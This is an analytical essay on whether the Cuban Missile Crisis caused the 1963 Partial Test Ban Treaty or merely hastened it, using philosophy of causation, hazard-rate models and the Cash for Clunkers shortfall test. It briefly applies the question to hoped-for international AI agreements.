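# Did the crisis cause the agreement or only bring it forward? Judging the effect of shocks on arms control

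## The 1963 test ban and the question about the missile crisis

In the Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963, the United States, the Soviet Union and the United Kingdom agreed not to explode nuclear weapons in the atmosphere, in outer space or under water. Many American writers call it the Limited Test Ban Treaty. It was the first agreement to regulate the nuclear competition between the two superpowers, and the three governments signed it about nine months after the Cuban Missile Crisis, in which Washington and Moscow had come close to nuclear war. Accounts of the period often treat the treaty as a result of the crisis. They may be right, but the crisis may only have brought forward a treaty that the same governments would have signed a little later anyway.

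### What a test ban forbids

A nuclear test is a trial explosion that shows weapon designers whether a new device works and how powerful it is. A test ban forbids these explosions but lets a country keep its bombs and build more. The 1963 treaty also did not restrict the use of nuclear weapons in war, and American officials took care to reassure their generals of this. A ban can, however, make new designs harder to develop and make it harder for countries without nuclear weapons to acquire them.

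A comprehensive test ban covers every nuclear test, while a partial ban covers tests in the atmosphere, outer space and the sea but leaves underground tests legal. The negotiators spent most of their time on the comprehensive ban but ended up with the partial one, for reasons related to fallout and earthquakes.

A nuclear explosion in the open air throws up radioactive dust, called fallout. Wind and rain often bring it down far away. Fallout became a public issue in early 1954, when the American "Bravo" test in the Pacific, about a thousand times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb, contaminated the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, the *Lucky Dragon*. One of the crew died, and radiation certainly played a part, according to *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003), a history with declassified documents. Burr and Montford count 231 atmospheric tests by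 the three powers between 1953 and 1958.

The Atomic Energy Commission, the agency in charge of American nuclear weapons development, denied that any of this harmed people's health. Its internal studies were less reassuring, especially about strontium-90, a radioactive product of the explosions that gets into food and settles in bone. According to the JFK Library, radioactive deposits turned up in wheat and milk in the northern United States in 1959, which gave even people who did not follow arms control a reason to object. The size of the harm remains uncertain. Burr and Montford cite a 2001 study by American health agencies, which tentatively concluded that fallout from 1950s tests may have caused more than 11,000 cancer deaths in the United States.

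### Why underground tests led to a dispute over inspection

A well-contained underground test puts little or no fallout into the air, but it is also much harder for other countries to detect. An explosion in the open leaves debris that they can collect from the air far from the site, while a buried one produces a tremor that can be mistaken for an earthquake.

The American answer was on-site inspection. Alexander Akalovsky, one of the American negotiators, explained in an interview published by the Association for Diplomatic Studies and Training (ADST, 2016) that a country that saw a suspicious "wiggle on the seismograph" could send a team to the source of the tremor to find out what had happened.

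In the summer of 1958 scientists from both sides met in Geneva to work out whether a test ban could be policed. They concluded that a network of 170 monitoring posts would detect atmospheric tests down to one kiloton (the force of a thousand tons of TNT) and 90 percent of underground tests down to five kilotons. Their report was vague about who would staff the posts and how the organisation running them would decide that a tremor called for an on-site inspection, and governments argued over both questions for years. New American data soon made agreement harder by suggesting, wrongly, that the scientists had badly underrated the difficulty of telling a test from an earthquake.

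Both sides had reasons beyond seismology for their positions on inspection. Many in Washington believed that the Soviet Union would test in secret without inspections, and conservative senators would accept only an ironclad system. President Dwight Eisenhower also liked inspection because it would bring outside observers into a closed society, which was close to what Moscow feared. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, regarded inspectors as spies. In his memoirs, which Burr and Montford quote, he admitted that inspectors might have seen "that we were in a relatively weak position."

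A partial ban forbids only the tests that other countries can detect from outside, so it needs no on-site inspections and avoids the dispute over them. However, it allows testing to continue underground.

### From the first talks to the treaty

The Soviet Union first proposed a test ban in May 1955, as part of a disarmament plan that also called for closing all foreign military bases. The United States was never going to accept that. Kimball and Boese (2003), in *Limited Test Ban Treaty Turns 50*, describe the proposals both sides made in these years as mainly attempts to score propaganda points.

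Serious talks began in Geneva on 31 October 1958. The Soviet government had announced in March that it was halting its tests, and in August Eisenhower offered to stop for a year if the others did the same. All three countries hurried through some last tests in September and October and then stopped. No treaty backed this moratorium, and any of the three could end it at will.

By the spring of 1960 the negotiators were close to an agreement. They had agreed to ban all tests except small underground ones, which a further moratorium would cover. The leaders still had to settle how many inspections each country would allow and how long the moratorium would last. They might have done so at a summit in Paris in May, but on 1 May Soviet forces shot down an American U-2 spy plane over Soviet territory, which ended hope of an agreement at the summit.

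John F. Kennedy became president in January 1961 and resumed the talks, without much success. On 30 August 1961, during a confrontation over West Berlin, the Soviet Union announced that it would resume testing, and it broke the moratorium at the start of September. The United States resumed underground tests the same month and atmospheric tests in April 1962. Kimball and Boese put the number of nuclear tests in 1962 at 178, a record at the time. In August 1962 the American and British governments offered Moscow a choice between a comprehensive and a partial draft treaty, and Moscow accepted neither.

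In October 1962 American reconnaissance aircraft photographed Soviet nuclear missile sites under construction in Cuba. Kennedy imposed a naval blockade, and the two governments were close to war until 28 October, when Khrushchev agreed to remove the missiles. *The Cuban Missile Crisis at 60* (Allison, 2022) reports that during the crisis Kennedy told his brother the odds of nuclear war were between one in three and even.

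Both leaders raised arms control in the letters they exchanged as the crisis ended. Khrushchev wrote that he wanted to keep discussing a prohibition of nuclear weapons. Kennedy answered that perhaps they could now "make real progress in this vital field", according to the U.S. State Department's *Summary of Print Volume VII*, a digest of the American documents.

In December 1962 Khrushchev offered two or three inspections a year, while Kennedy's negotiators were asking for eight to ten, and the two sides were still arguing about the number in the spring. On 10 June 1963, in a speech at American University in Washington, Kennedy announced new talks in Moscow and promised that the United States would not test in the atmosphere as long as other countries refrained. On 2 July Khrushchev, who had until then insisted on a comprehensive ban, said that he would accept a partial one.

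The remaining steps took less than three months. The Moscow talks opened on 15 July, and the negotiators initialled the finished text on 25 July. The three governments signed the treaty on 5 August 1963. The United States Senate approved it on 24 September by 80 votes to 19, and it entered into force on 10 October.

The treaty largely achieved the reduction in fallout that the public had wanted, although France and China did not join and tested in the atmosphere until 1974 and 1980 respectively. It did much less to slow the arms race. The American and Soviet programmes moved underground, where testing became routine for the next three decades. Negotiators did not complete a comprehensive test ban treaty until 1996, and it is still not in force.

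### Two claims about the crisis

The three governments negotiated for nearly four years before the crisis without producing a treaty, then signed one within about nine months of it. The usual claim that the crisis led to the treaty rests largely on that contrast. MacDonald (2013), in *The Partial Test Ban Treaty*, writes that people had proposed a ban as early as 1954, but that only the missile crisis "finally added a sense of urgency" and helped the negotiators get past their deadlocks. *Reframing the Cuban Missile Crisis in (Postcolonial) Time and Space* (2022), an essay on the international relations blog Duck of Minerva, makes the stronger claim that the crisis made the treaty "possible, even necessary". The argument also appears in writing on AI policy. *Skynet Isn't Sci-Fi*, from the GW Regulatory Studies Center, draws a lesson for AI from the early nuclear age, arguing that effective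 treaties emerged only after two decades of escalation and the near-miss over Cuba.

Officials from the time give some support to the usual claim that the crisis led to the treaty. Glenn Seaborg, who chaired the Atomic Energy Commission under Kennedy, recalled that after the crisis Kennedy was "more passionately devoted to arms control than any president I have known". James Goodby, who drafted much of the partial treaty, told the Association for Diplomatic Studies and Training that the thaw of 1963 was usually explained by "looking down the atomic barrel", which had made both leaders want to do something. He said there was clearly a lot of truth in that explanation.

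The rival claim is that the crisis only brought forward a treaty the three governments were already moving towards. By October 1962 the public had been worrying about fallout for eight years, the governments had been through most of the arguments, and a draft of the partial treaty existed. Several accounts contain parts of this argument. Not Even Past's *Crises as Catalysts* traces the treaty to proposals by the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, a US government body created in September 1961, and describes the aftermath of the crisis as the window of opportunity in which those proposals succeeded. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Limited or Partial Test Ban Treaty (LTBT/PTBT)* (2016) quotes a textbook by Robert Williams and Paul Viotti that calls the treaty "a direct response" to concern about environmental damage from testing. If that concern was the main reason for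 the treaty, it began long before the crisis and would have continued without it.

Few of these writers choose clearly between the two claims, and some partly accept both. The Duck of Minerva essay calls the crisis "even necessary", but it dates the demand for a halt to testing back to the Indian prime minister Jawaharlal Nehru in 1954 and says that the treaty built on concerns already well established in Washington under Eisenhower. The historical verdicts tend to use words that fit either claim. The museum also calls the crisis an impetus for the treaty, and the historian Lawrence Wittner, in *Looking Back*, says that it gave "new impetus" to efforts to ban testing. "Impetus", like "urgency" and "catalyst", could mean that the crisis restarted a stalled negotiation or that it sped up one already moving.

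### Accelerant, cause, baseline and closing date

The difference between causing a decision and bringing it forward can be seen when a family replaces an old roof. They have had a roofer's quote since the spring. In October a storm sends water through the bedroom ceiling. They ring the roofer the next morning and have a new roof by the end of the week.

The storm is a *shock*, a sudden event that draws attention to a danger. Whether it deserves the credit for the new roof depends on the *baseline*, which is what would probably have happened without it. If the family had saved the money and meant to ring the roofer before Christmas, the storm was an *accelerant*, a shock that brings forward something that would have happened anyway, in this case by a few weeks. If the quote would have stayed on the table until they sold the house, the storm was a *cause of the outcome*, a shock without which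 the thing would never have happened, or would have been much less likely. The neighbours, who saw a storm one day and a roofer the next, cannot tell which it was without knowing about the family's savings and plans.

Perhaps the family would have called in March even without the storm, but the roofer is retiring at New Year and nobody else in the district does the work. New Year is then the *closing date*, after which the job can no longer be done or would no longer be useful. In that case the storm brought the call forward by only five months, but it still decided whether the house got a new roof.

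For the test ban, the shock is the missile crisis, and the baseline is what the talks would have produced if Khrushchev had never sent missiles to Cuba. The closing date is the point after which the three governments could no longer have agreed or a ban would no longer have served its purpose.

Some people who work on AI expect a shock to lead to an agreement in their field too. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) includes an imagined future in which governments shut down a dangerous AI system, treat the episode as a "warning shot" and agree to restrict the training of new ones. If the missile crisis caused the test ban, a frightening enough incident might bring about an AI agreement that nobody was close to making. But if the crisis only brought the ban forward, an incident may do little to speed up an AI agreement unless negotiators have already spent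 years working on one.

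## Saying exactly which agreement is meant

Suppose that without the missile crisis the three governments would have signed the same text in March 1964, seven months later than they did. If "the test ban" means the signing of August 1963, the crisis caused it, because otherwise nobody would have signed anything that August. If it means a partial ban, whenever signed, the crisis only brought it forward. Two people who use the term in these different ways can agree about everything that happened and would have happened, and no archival document can settle their disagreement, because it is only about what the term means. The first step in judging a shock is therefore to specify the outcome, preferably before looking at the evidence.

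### Fragile and robust events

The vocabulary for this step comes from the philosopher David Lewis. His *Postscripts to "Causation"* (1986) calls an event *fragile* to the extent that it could not have happened at a different time or in a different way, and *robust* if it could have. If a singer has laryngitis, the organisers can say that they are postponing the concert, which treats it as robust, or that they are cancelling it and putting on another one next month, which treats it as fragile. They mean the same thing either way. Lewis thought that there was no right answer about which it is, because that depends on what people choose to call "the concert". Nobody has settled that exactly, just as nobody has settled exactly where Silicon Valley ends.

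The choice still affects what counts as a cause. In one of Lewis's examples, a man eats a big dinner and then some poisoned chocolates. The food slows the poison, so he dies a little later than he would have on an empty stomach. If we define the event as his death at that exact moment, the dinner is one of its causes, which we would not normally say.

A fragile reading of the 1963 treaty has the same problem. On this reading, anything that moved the signing by even a day is a cause of it, so there is no longer a distinction between causing the treaty and bringing it forward. Events that delayed the treaty also count as causes. If the negotiators would otherwise have settled at the Paris summit of May 1960, then without the loss of the U-2 spy plane there would have been no test ban to sign in August 1963, and the U-2 affair therefore helped to cause the treaty it had delayed by three years.

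An event can also be made too robust. Lewis (2004), in *Causation as Influence*, imagines someone arguing that nothing ever causes a death, since we all die sooner or later. By that argument, the hanging of the Australian outlaw Ned Kelly was not a cause of his death. Lewis answers that without the hanging Kelly would have died a different death. Similarly, if a test ban signed in 2040 would count as the same outcome as the one signed in 1963, hardly any shock could have caused the ban, because governments would probably have signed one by 2040 anyway.

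People usually count an event as the same event if its date moves within limits. Lewis once put off a seminar talk from October to December, and described this as postponing the talk because he "wanted that very event to take place." A test ban can be delayed longer than a seminar talk and still count as the same agreement, but not indefinitely. The partial ban was meant largely to stop fallout, and a ban signed after thirty more years of atmospheric testing would have come too late to prevent most of it. This is one reason a description of the outcome needs a closing date.

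### Why lightning causes a fire and rain does not

Treating the treaty as robust does not fully solve the problem, because we use the word "cause" oddly when something changes only the date of an event. The standard example is from Bennett's *Event-causation* (1987). Heavy rain falls on a forest in April, electrical storms follow in May and June, and in June lightning starts a fire. Without the April rain, the forest would have caught fire in May. The rain postponed the fire by a month, but nobody would say it caused the fire.

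In the reverse case, no rain falls and lightning sets the dry forest alight in May. Without that strike, another would have started the fire in June. Most people would call the May lightning a cause of the fire. Yet the rain and the lightning each changed the date of the fire by a month, and neither determined whether the forest would ever burn.

Bennett uses an example to show how strong this habit is. You learn that Bennett moved in a way that affected when a stone fell off a wall, and you have to guess whether informed observers said that the movement caused the fall. At this point you have no basis for a guess. Then you learn that the stone would have fallen later without the movement, and the guess becomes easy.

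Bennett thought that the asymmetry was part of what the word "cause" means. To cause a fire is to make something burn at a certain time "rather than later or never". If Bennett is right, the ordinary claim that the missile crisis caused the test ban is true whether the treaty would otherwise have come later or never. A historian who says this may be using the word correctly without telling the reader which of the two applies, and that is the distinction needed here.

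Penelope Mackie instead traced the asymmetry to how delaying and hastening relate to preventing. To postpone the fire, the rain first had to prevent one in May, so we think of it as preventing fires and are reluctant to call it a cause of one as well. Mackie left open whether delayers are causes, but was inclined to think that they are and that it only sounds odd to say so. Lewis came to accept both hasteners and delayers as causes, because the time of the event depends on them. That restores the symmetry, but it also means that any shock that changed the date of a treaty counts as a cause of it, even if we regard the treaty as robust.

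Jonathan Schaffer's explanation is pragmatic, which means it is about what speakers care about and not what causes what. We see ourselves as able to step in and change the course of events. A hastener takes away our chance to do so, while a delayer gives us more time, and we pay more attention to the loss because it is final. Bennett was already sceptical of pragmatic explanations in 1987, though he considered different ones. One was that hasteners are more common than delayers, so listeners assume a cause brought its effect forward. Bennett thought this would be an excellent answer if it were true, but that it was "blatantly false".

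Psychologists have found some signs that people mix up the two questions. *Causing time* (Greville, Buehner and Johansen, 2020) describes a 1986 experiment in which a light was certain to come on and pressing a key could only bring it forward or delay it. The experimenters asked participants to rate whether pressing the key affected whether the light came on, and the ratings were higher when the key brought the light forward. A later experiment by other researchers, about bacteria and stomach cramps, found no significant effect of this kind, so the tendency may not be general.

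Greville and colleagues then put the question differently. They told participants that a shape on the screen would always light up, and asked only whether clicking a button changed when it did. In the first experiment, clicking had a 60 or 80 percent chance of moving the event by two or four seconds. Participants' ratings followed the real probabilities fairly well, and this was generally true whether the button made the shape light up earlier or later. The experiment dealt with seconds on a screen, not months of diplomacy, but the results suggest that people can judge a change of date reasonably well once they are told that this is the question.

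### Could the event more easily have failed?

Caroline Touborg's account handles some cases the others get wrong. It relies on the *security* of an event, which is how much would have had to be different for the event not to happen. A goal from a difficult free kick has low security, because the ball would have missed if the player had struck it slightly differently. A goal in training, into an empty net from close range, has high security. Touborg suggests that we call something a cause of an event only if the event could more easily have failed to happen without it.

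In the forest example, the May lightning passes this test because without it, only the June strike could burn the forest, and the forest would survive if that strike missed. The April rain fails because it removed one of the two opportunities for a fire, and we say that the forest burned in spite of it.

So far this only matches the familiar pattern. The more interesting evidence for Touborg's account comes from two cases, both adapted from Mackie, in which the pattern reverses:

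- Suzy is planning to go to Greece in October. A change in her teaching schedule makes that impossible, so she goes in September instead. The change brought the trip forward, but we would not say that it caused the trip. Before the change she could have gone in either month, and afterwards only in September, so the trip had become easier to lose.
- A snake bites Billy, and the hospital gives him an antidote. The poison would have killed him within two hours. He dies after twelve, from a reaction to the antidote. The antidote delayed his death, but we do call it a cause. Once he had received it, two things could kill him instead of one.

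These cases count against any explanation that relies only on whether the event came earlier or later, including Schaffer's. In another case, from Mackie, a signal operator switches a train onto a slightly shorter track and it arrives five minutes early. Neither "because of" nor "in spite of" sounds right as a description of how the switch relates to the train's arrival. The train was equally likely to arrive on either track, so the operator made no difference to whether it did.

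Touborg's test is useful for shocks too, because some of them bring an agreement forward without helping it. Imagine that two governments expect an election to bring opponents of a treaty to power, and hurry to sign before polling day. The election date moved the signing forward in the same way that the schedule moved Suzy's trip. The treaty would have been safer with no election coming, and it would be strange to give the election credit for it. (If the two governments would have dithered for ever without a deadline, the verdict changes, because then the deadline made the treaty more likely.)

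However, the test does not separate an accelerant from a cause of the outcome. Suppose that worry about fallout would have produced a partial ban by 1965 in any case, and that the missile crisis gave the leaders a second reason to sign one. The crisis then passes Touborg's test, as the May lightning does, because it added a second route to a treaty. But a treaty was coming anyway, so the crisis was only an accelerant. This is not really an objection to Touborg, who set out to explain something different, namely when people call something a cause, and who treats the test as necessary but not sufficient.

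Touborg's notion of security also has no unit, so we can say that a treaty was more secure with the crisis than without it, but not by how much. Someone deciding what to prepare for the next crisis would want to know whether the chance of a treaty rose from 95 to 99 percent or from 10 to 60. Answering that requires probabilities and a formula for the change in odds.

For these reasons, it is better not to use the word "cause" on its own when talking about shocks and treaties. *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001), an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives the example of rain that delays a fire. Common sense denies that the rain caused the fire but accepts that it caused the delay. Similarly, the missile crisis could have caused the treaty to come in 1963 instead of 1965 without determining whether there would be a treaty at all.

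### Four descriptions of the outcome in 1963

A writer discussing the crisis might mean at least four things by "the test ban". The table lists some ways events could have gone without the crisis and shows whether each would count as the same outcome.

| What might have happened instead | The treaty signed that August | A partial ban among the three powers | Any binding US-Soviet limit on testing | A comprehensive ban |
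|---|---|---|---|---|
| The same text, signed in March 1964 | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| A treaty banning all tests except small underground ones | No | No | Yes | No |
| A treaty banning every test, with a few inspections a year | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| A new moratorium without a treaty | No | No | No | No |

If the outcome is the treaty signed that August, it almost certainly would not have happened without the crisis, because the negotiators would have been very unlikely to finish on the same day. We can conclude this without knowing anything about fallout, inspections or Khrushchev's reasons, which suggests that the question is too easy.

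If the agreement meant is a partial ban among the three powers, the question is whether they would have signed one later, before the closing date. This is much harder to answer. It depends largely on what changed Khrushchev's mind between the August 1962 draft and the following July, and on whether he would have changed it without the crisis.

The third description, any binding US-Soviet limit on testing, leaves less room for the crisis to have made a difference. Every partial ban among the three powers is also a binding US-Soviet limit, so if a partial ban had a 50 percent chance without the crisis, some binding limit had at least that chance. The chance was probably higher, because there were other ways to get a limit, such as returning to the terms that the negotiators had nearly agreed in the spring of 1960. A historian using this description would also have to consider treaties that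 nobody had drafted, such as a cap on the number of tests each year.

The governments did not agree on a comprehensive ban in 1963, so the crisis cannot have caused one or brought one forward then. The crisis may have made such a ban more or less likely, and whether the partial ban took the place of a comprehensive one is a separate question. Negotiators did not complete the comprehensive treaty until 1996, 34 years after the crisis, and much else happened in between.

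The second of the four descriptions is the most useful for judging the crisis's effect. From here on, "the outcome" means a partial ban among the three powers, whatever its exact wording, signed before the closing date.

The main reason for using this description is that the evidence could still show either that the crisis caused the outcome or that it only brought it forward. The description also fits what the public had wanted from a treaty, since a partial ban signed in March 1964 would have stopped nearly as much fallout as the one signed in August 1963. A cap of fifty tests a year would count as a binding limit under the third description, but it could have left a lot of fallout in the air. Both sides had also seen the terms of a partial ban before October 1962, so researchers have something definite to look for in documents from before and after the crisis.

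The second description counts only a partial ban as agreement, so it would record a comprehensive ban as a failure to agree. If the three governments would have signed a comprehensive ban without the crisis, the crisis would count as a cause of the agreement even though it left the world with a weaker treaty. This does not seem likely enough to justify a different description, but it would have to be ruled out before a high score for the crisis could be taken as evidence that the crisis did any good.

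### Changing the description halfway through an argument

Even a writer who starts with a clear description of the agreement can lose track of it, as in the following argument. Without the missile crisis, the leaders would not have written to each other as they did in October 1962, the Moscow talks would not have opened the following July, and there would have been no treaty in August. Therefore, without the crisis, the superpowers would have gone on testing in the open air.

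The first part may well be true, but it is about the treaty signed that August, while the conclusion is about any partial ban at any date. To reach that conclusion, the writer has to show that the three governments would not have signed a partial ban in 1964 or 1965 either, which is the point in dispute. Lewis criticised philosophers for a similar move. They accept that an event could have happened somewhat later and still been the same event, but when they need to prove that something caused it, they treat even a tiny delay as enough to make it a different one.

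Sceptics about the crisis can make the opposite mistake. They may reasonably point out that governments had been negotiating since 1958 under growing public pressure, and that some limit on testing was bound to come eventually. If they conclude from this that the crisis made no difference to the partial ban, they have switched from the third description to the second. The limit could instead have been a ban on large underground tests, or a treaty in 1975.

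The usual case for the crisis makes a less obvious change of this kind when it contrasts the long failure before the crisis with the quick success after it. The failure was mostly over a comprehensive ban, and the success was a partial one. A partial ban on the terms offered in August 1962 had been on offer for only about two months before the crisis, and agreement took about nine months after it. That is the fair comparison, and the contrast is much weaker. Earlier discussion of partial bans might strengthen the contrast, but that would need separate evidence.

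MacDonald's account, in which the crisis helped the negotiators get past their deadlocks, needs similar care. The negotiators never resolved the worst deadlock, over on-site inspections, and instead signed a treaty that did not need them.

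## Measuring a change of date and a change of odds

Fairly simple arithmetic can separate a shock's effect on the date of an agreement from its effect on the chance of ever reaching one. The calculation uses the chance of an agreement in any given month and the number of months left before the closing date. Neither number is in any archive, but rough guesses are often enough to show which kind of effect a shock could have had.

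### The chance of an agreement before the closing date

The *monthly rate* is the chance per month that governments reach an agreement, given that they have not reached one yet. If it is 2 percent every month, the chance of no agreement after one month is 98 percent, and after two months it is 0.98 × 0.98, or about 96 percent. After 24 months it is about 62 percent, so there is about a 38 percent chance that the governments have agreed by then.

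The usual formula uses the number e (about 2.718), which lets the agreement come at any moment and not just once a month. If the monthly rate is h and the closing date is T months away, then:

chance of an agreement = 1 − e^(−hT)

With h = 0.02 and T = 24, hT is 0.48 and the answer is again 38 percent.

Now let a shock raise the rate for a while before the closing date. Multiply the extra rate by the number of months it lasts, and call the result D. A shock that doubles a rate of 0.02 for 12 months adds 0.02 × 12, so D = 0.24. The exponent grows from hT to hT + D, and the chance of ever agreeing rises by:

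gain = e^(−hT) × (1 − e^(−D))

The first factor, e^(−hT), is the chance that no agreement would have come without the shock. The second is the strength of the push, meaning the chance that it would produce an agreement by itself. We multiply them because the shock changes whether there is an agreement only if the push works and nothing else would have.

The formula also limits how much any shock can raise the probability of an agreement. The gain cannot exceed e^(−hT), however large D becomes. If an agreement was 99 percent likely without the shock, the shock could add at most one percentage point.

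### The same shock with 24 months left and with 240

In this invented example, with 24 months to the closing date, the shock raises the chance of an agreement from 38 to 51 percent. With 240 months to go, the chance is already above 99 percent without the shock, and the same shock adds about 0.2 percentage points.

The table counts the outcomes of 1,000 hypothetical histories that all start from the same point. It treats the shock as a second route to agreement, independent of the first.

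| What happens | 24 months left | 240 months left |
|---|---|---|
| An agreement, on the same date as without the shock | 323 | 803 |
| An agreement that the shock brought forward | 59 | 189 |
| An agreement that would never have come without the shock | 132 | 2 |
| No agreement | 487 | 6 |

(The middle column adds up to 1,001 because of rounding.)

The shock is the same in both columns, and in each it makes a difference in 191 of the 1,000 histories. With 24 months left, 132 of those 191 would otherwise have had no agreement, so the shock is largely a cause of the agreement. With 240 months left, only 2 would have had none, so the shock almost always just brings the agreement forward.

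A shock that only brings an agreement forward can still matter a good deal. In the 189 histories where this happened, the agreement was reached an average of about four years earlier. For a ban on atmospheric tests, that could mean four fewer years of fallout.

The table also shows how easy it is to give a shock too much credit in hindsight. Historians usually start from an agreement that happened. With 24 months left, 513 histories contain an agreement, and the agreement needed the shock in only 132 of them, about a quarter. Among agreements signed during the 12 months when the rate was higher, the share is about 35 percent. So a shock can substantially improve the odds of an agreement even when a treaty signed soon afterwards would probably have come anyway.

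### Rates that change and closing dates that move

The monthly rate of agreement in a real negotiation is rarely constant. Talks stall, governments face elections, and negotiators settle one issue and get stuck on the next. Williams's *Long-Term Effects in Models with Temporal Dependence*, a technical appendix on political science methods, shows that the long-term effect of a change depends on how the underlying rate rises or falls over time.

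Part of the formula still holds if we replace hT with the sum of the monthly rates up to the closing date, whatever their pattern. But the effect of a shock then depends on when it happens. Suppose the rate is 1 percent a month in the first year and 3 percent in the second, which gives the same total of 0.48. Doubling the rate in the first year adds 7 percentage points to the chance of an agreement, while doubling it in the second adds 19.

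A harder problem is whether a shock multiplies the existing rate of agreement or adds a fixed amount to it. Suppose talks are stalled, with a monthly rate of 0.1 percent and 24 months left. A shock that doubles this rate for a year raises the chance of an agreement by about one point, while one that adds two percentage points a month, as in the original example, raises it by 21 points. The assumption also affects where shocks matter most. If they add a fixed amount, they matter most where talks are least advanced. If a year-long shock doubles the rate, the gain is greatest when the rate is already about 3.4 percent a month, and smaller when talks are closer to success.

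Some shocks lower the rate, as the downing of the U-2 did in May 1960. D is then negative, and the same formula gives the loss. Halving the 2 percent rate for 12 months cuts the chance of agreement within 24 months from 38 to 30 percent.

A single shock can also raise the rate of agreement and then lower it. Leaders may give a danger their full attention for six months and then lose interest, or opponents of a treaty may organise against it. If the rate doubles for six months and then halves for twelve, the two effects cancel and D is zero. The chance of an agreement is still 38 percent, but any agreement tends to come earlier. Such a shock is an accelerant even though the closing date is near, so an estimate of D has to cover both the period when the rate is higher and the period when it is lower.

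A shock can also move the closing date. If it doubles the rate for 12 months but brings the closing date forward from 24 months away to 12, the chance of an agreement stays the same, because the rate is twice as high for half as long. The earlier example of two governments that hurry to sign before an election works this way. A shock that leaves the rate alone but moves the closing date from 24 months away to 36 raises the chance to 51 percent, as much as doubling the rate for a year with the closing date unchanged. Working out when the closing date fell for the test ban requires the evidence from 1963.

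### When agreement was impossible before the shock

So far we have assumed that every negotiation has some chance of success each month. But one government might never have accepted the terms, however long the talks went on. In that case the monthly rate was zero, and doubling it would have done nothing. To produce an agreement, the shock would have had to raise the rate above zero.

An ordinary duration model estimates how long an event takes to happen, and assumes that it will eventually happen in every case. That is a bad assumption for the return of a cancer that treatment may have cured, because some of the patients who have not relapsed never will. A *split-population duration model* separately estimates whether a case is at risk at all and how soon the event comes if it is. *Package {spduration}* (Beger, Chiba and colleagues, 2025), a manual for software that fits these models, calls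 the cases outside the risk group "immune, or cured". The software's online description, *spduration*, traces the approach back to medical statistics in 1949 and 1952.

In the notation used here, let p be the chance that agreement is possible at all. The chance of an agreement before the closing date becomes:

p × (1 − e^(−hT))

A shock can raise p, which makes a previously impossible agreement possible, or raise h, which speeds up an agreement that was already possible.

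*Splitting It Up* (Beger, Hill and colleagues, 2017) applies such a model to military coups. In a country that has had no coup, officers may still be able to seize power, or there may never have been a realistic prospect of it. A standard duration model assumes that both kinds of country will eventually have a coup. The article reports that when some cases are immune, a model that allows for them can predict events significantly better than standard duration models.

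Adding p can reverse the verdict on a shock. Imagine an observer who thinks it equally likely that an agreement is impossible and that it is possible with a monthly rate of 2 percent. Four years then pass without one. By Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on evidence, the chance that it is impossible should rise from 50 to 72 percent. Now a shock removes whatever the obstacle was, if there was one, and leaves the rate at 2 percent:

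| Time left | Chance of agreement without the shock | Chance with the shock | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 months | 11% | 38% | 28 points |
| 240 months | 27% | 99% | 72 points |

(The gains come from unrounded figures.)

In the simpler model, an agreement would have come anyway given plenty of time, so the shock only brought it forward. In this model, extra time makes the shock more important, because waiting cannot produce an agreement that is impossible without the shock.

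However, these models estimate how many cases are immune by comparing many countries or patients. With one negotiation there is nothing to compare, and four years without a treaty are consistent with both a blocked negotiation and a slow one. The 72 percent comes largely from the observer's starting guess of 50 percent. To improve on that estimate, a historian has to look for a specific obstacle that ruled out agreement before the shock, and for evidence that the shock removed it.

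### Looking for a shortfall afterwards

When there are many similar events, a more direct test is to check whether fewer of them follow later, as should happen if a shock only brings events forward.

We can see why by treating the 1,000 histories as 1,000 separate negotiations. In the first year, 213 reach agreement without the shock and 381 with it, a difference of 168. The shock therefore leaves fewer negotiations to settle in the second year, when 132 reach agreement, compared with 168 without the shock. This shortfall of 36 keeps growing in later years, and after 240 months it has offset 166 of the 168 extra agreements from the first year. With a closing date at 24 months, the shortfall would have offset only 36 of them.

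Economists have used this test on car sales. In the summer of 2009, during a recession, the US government's "Cash for Clunkers" scheme paid dealers $3,500 to $4,500 for each old, inefficient car that a customer traded in for a more efficient new one. It ran for a month, cost $2.85 billion and covered 677,842 purchases. The scheme was meant to bring purchases forward, and the dispute was about how much later people would otherwise have bought their cars. The Council of Economic Advisers expected that lower sales afterwards would take five years to cancel the gain, while the agency that ran the scheme estimated three years.

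National sales figures could not settle this, because car sales also vary for other reasons. In March 2010, for instance, Toyota offered cheap leases and interest-free loans, and other manufacturers copied it. Mian and Sufi (2010), in *The Effects of Fiscal Stimulus*, instead compared 957 American cities. The scheme was national, but it could have little effect in cities where few people owned a clunker beforehand, so those cities gave an idea of what would have happened without it.

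The published version, Mian and Sufi (2012), estimates that the scheme produced an additional 370,000 purchases in July and August 2009. This suggests roughly 300,000 of the buyers who used it would have bought a car in those two months anyway. Over the next ten months, car purchases were lower in cities with more clunkers than in the others, which offset most of the extra purchases. In the working paper, the reversal was almost complete by March 2010, seven months after the scheme ended.

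The working paper also shows how precisely the method could measure this. By the end of August, a city with one standard deviation more clunkers had bought extra cars equal to 21 percent of a normal month's sales. By the following June, the estimated difference was −1.6 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval from about −12 to +9. That interval includes a small lasting effect but excludes one as large as the initial jump.

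Mian and Sufi tried to rule out other explanations. Cities with many clunkers were poorer and more rural, but adjusting for such differences did not change the pattern. They also repeated the comparison as if the scheme had started in other months, going back to 2005, and found no similar jump or fall. When they studied the mortgage crisis, they found that cities where household debt had grown quickly lost car sales and did not regain them. This result shows that the data could reveal a lasting effect where there was one.

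This test would be much harder to run on arms control, mainly because governments sign a particular treaty only once. If the missile crisis pulled the partial ban forward from 1965, the shortfall would be one missing signing in 1965. But there would also be no signing that year if the ban would never have come without the crisis, so we cannot use its absence to tell the two cases apart.

Researchers could try to pool many crises and treaties, but they would still need a comparison group like the cities with few clunkers. Mian and Sufi note that their method would miss any effect the scheme had on the whole economy, including the comparison cities. A nuclear crisis between superpowers is likely to affect most arms control talks at once. Researchers would also need enough events to detect a slow reversal. If buyers had brought those 370,000 purchases forward evenly from the next five years,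 the shortfall would have been about 6,000 cars a month in a market of roughly a million. There are far fewer treaties than cars, and a shortfall of one or two over a decade could easily be chance.

### MacAskill's measure of contingency

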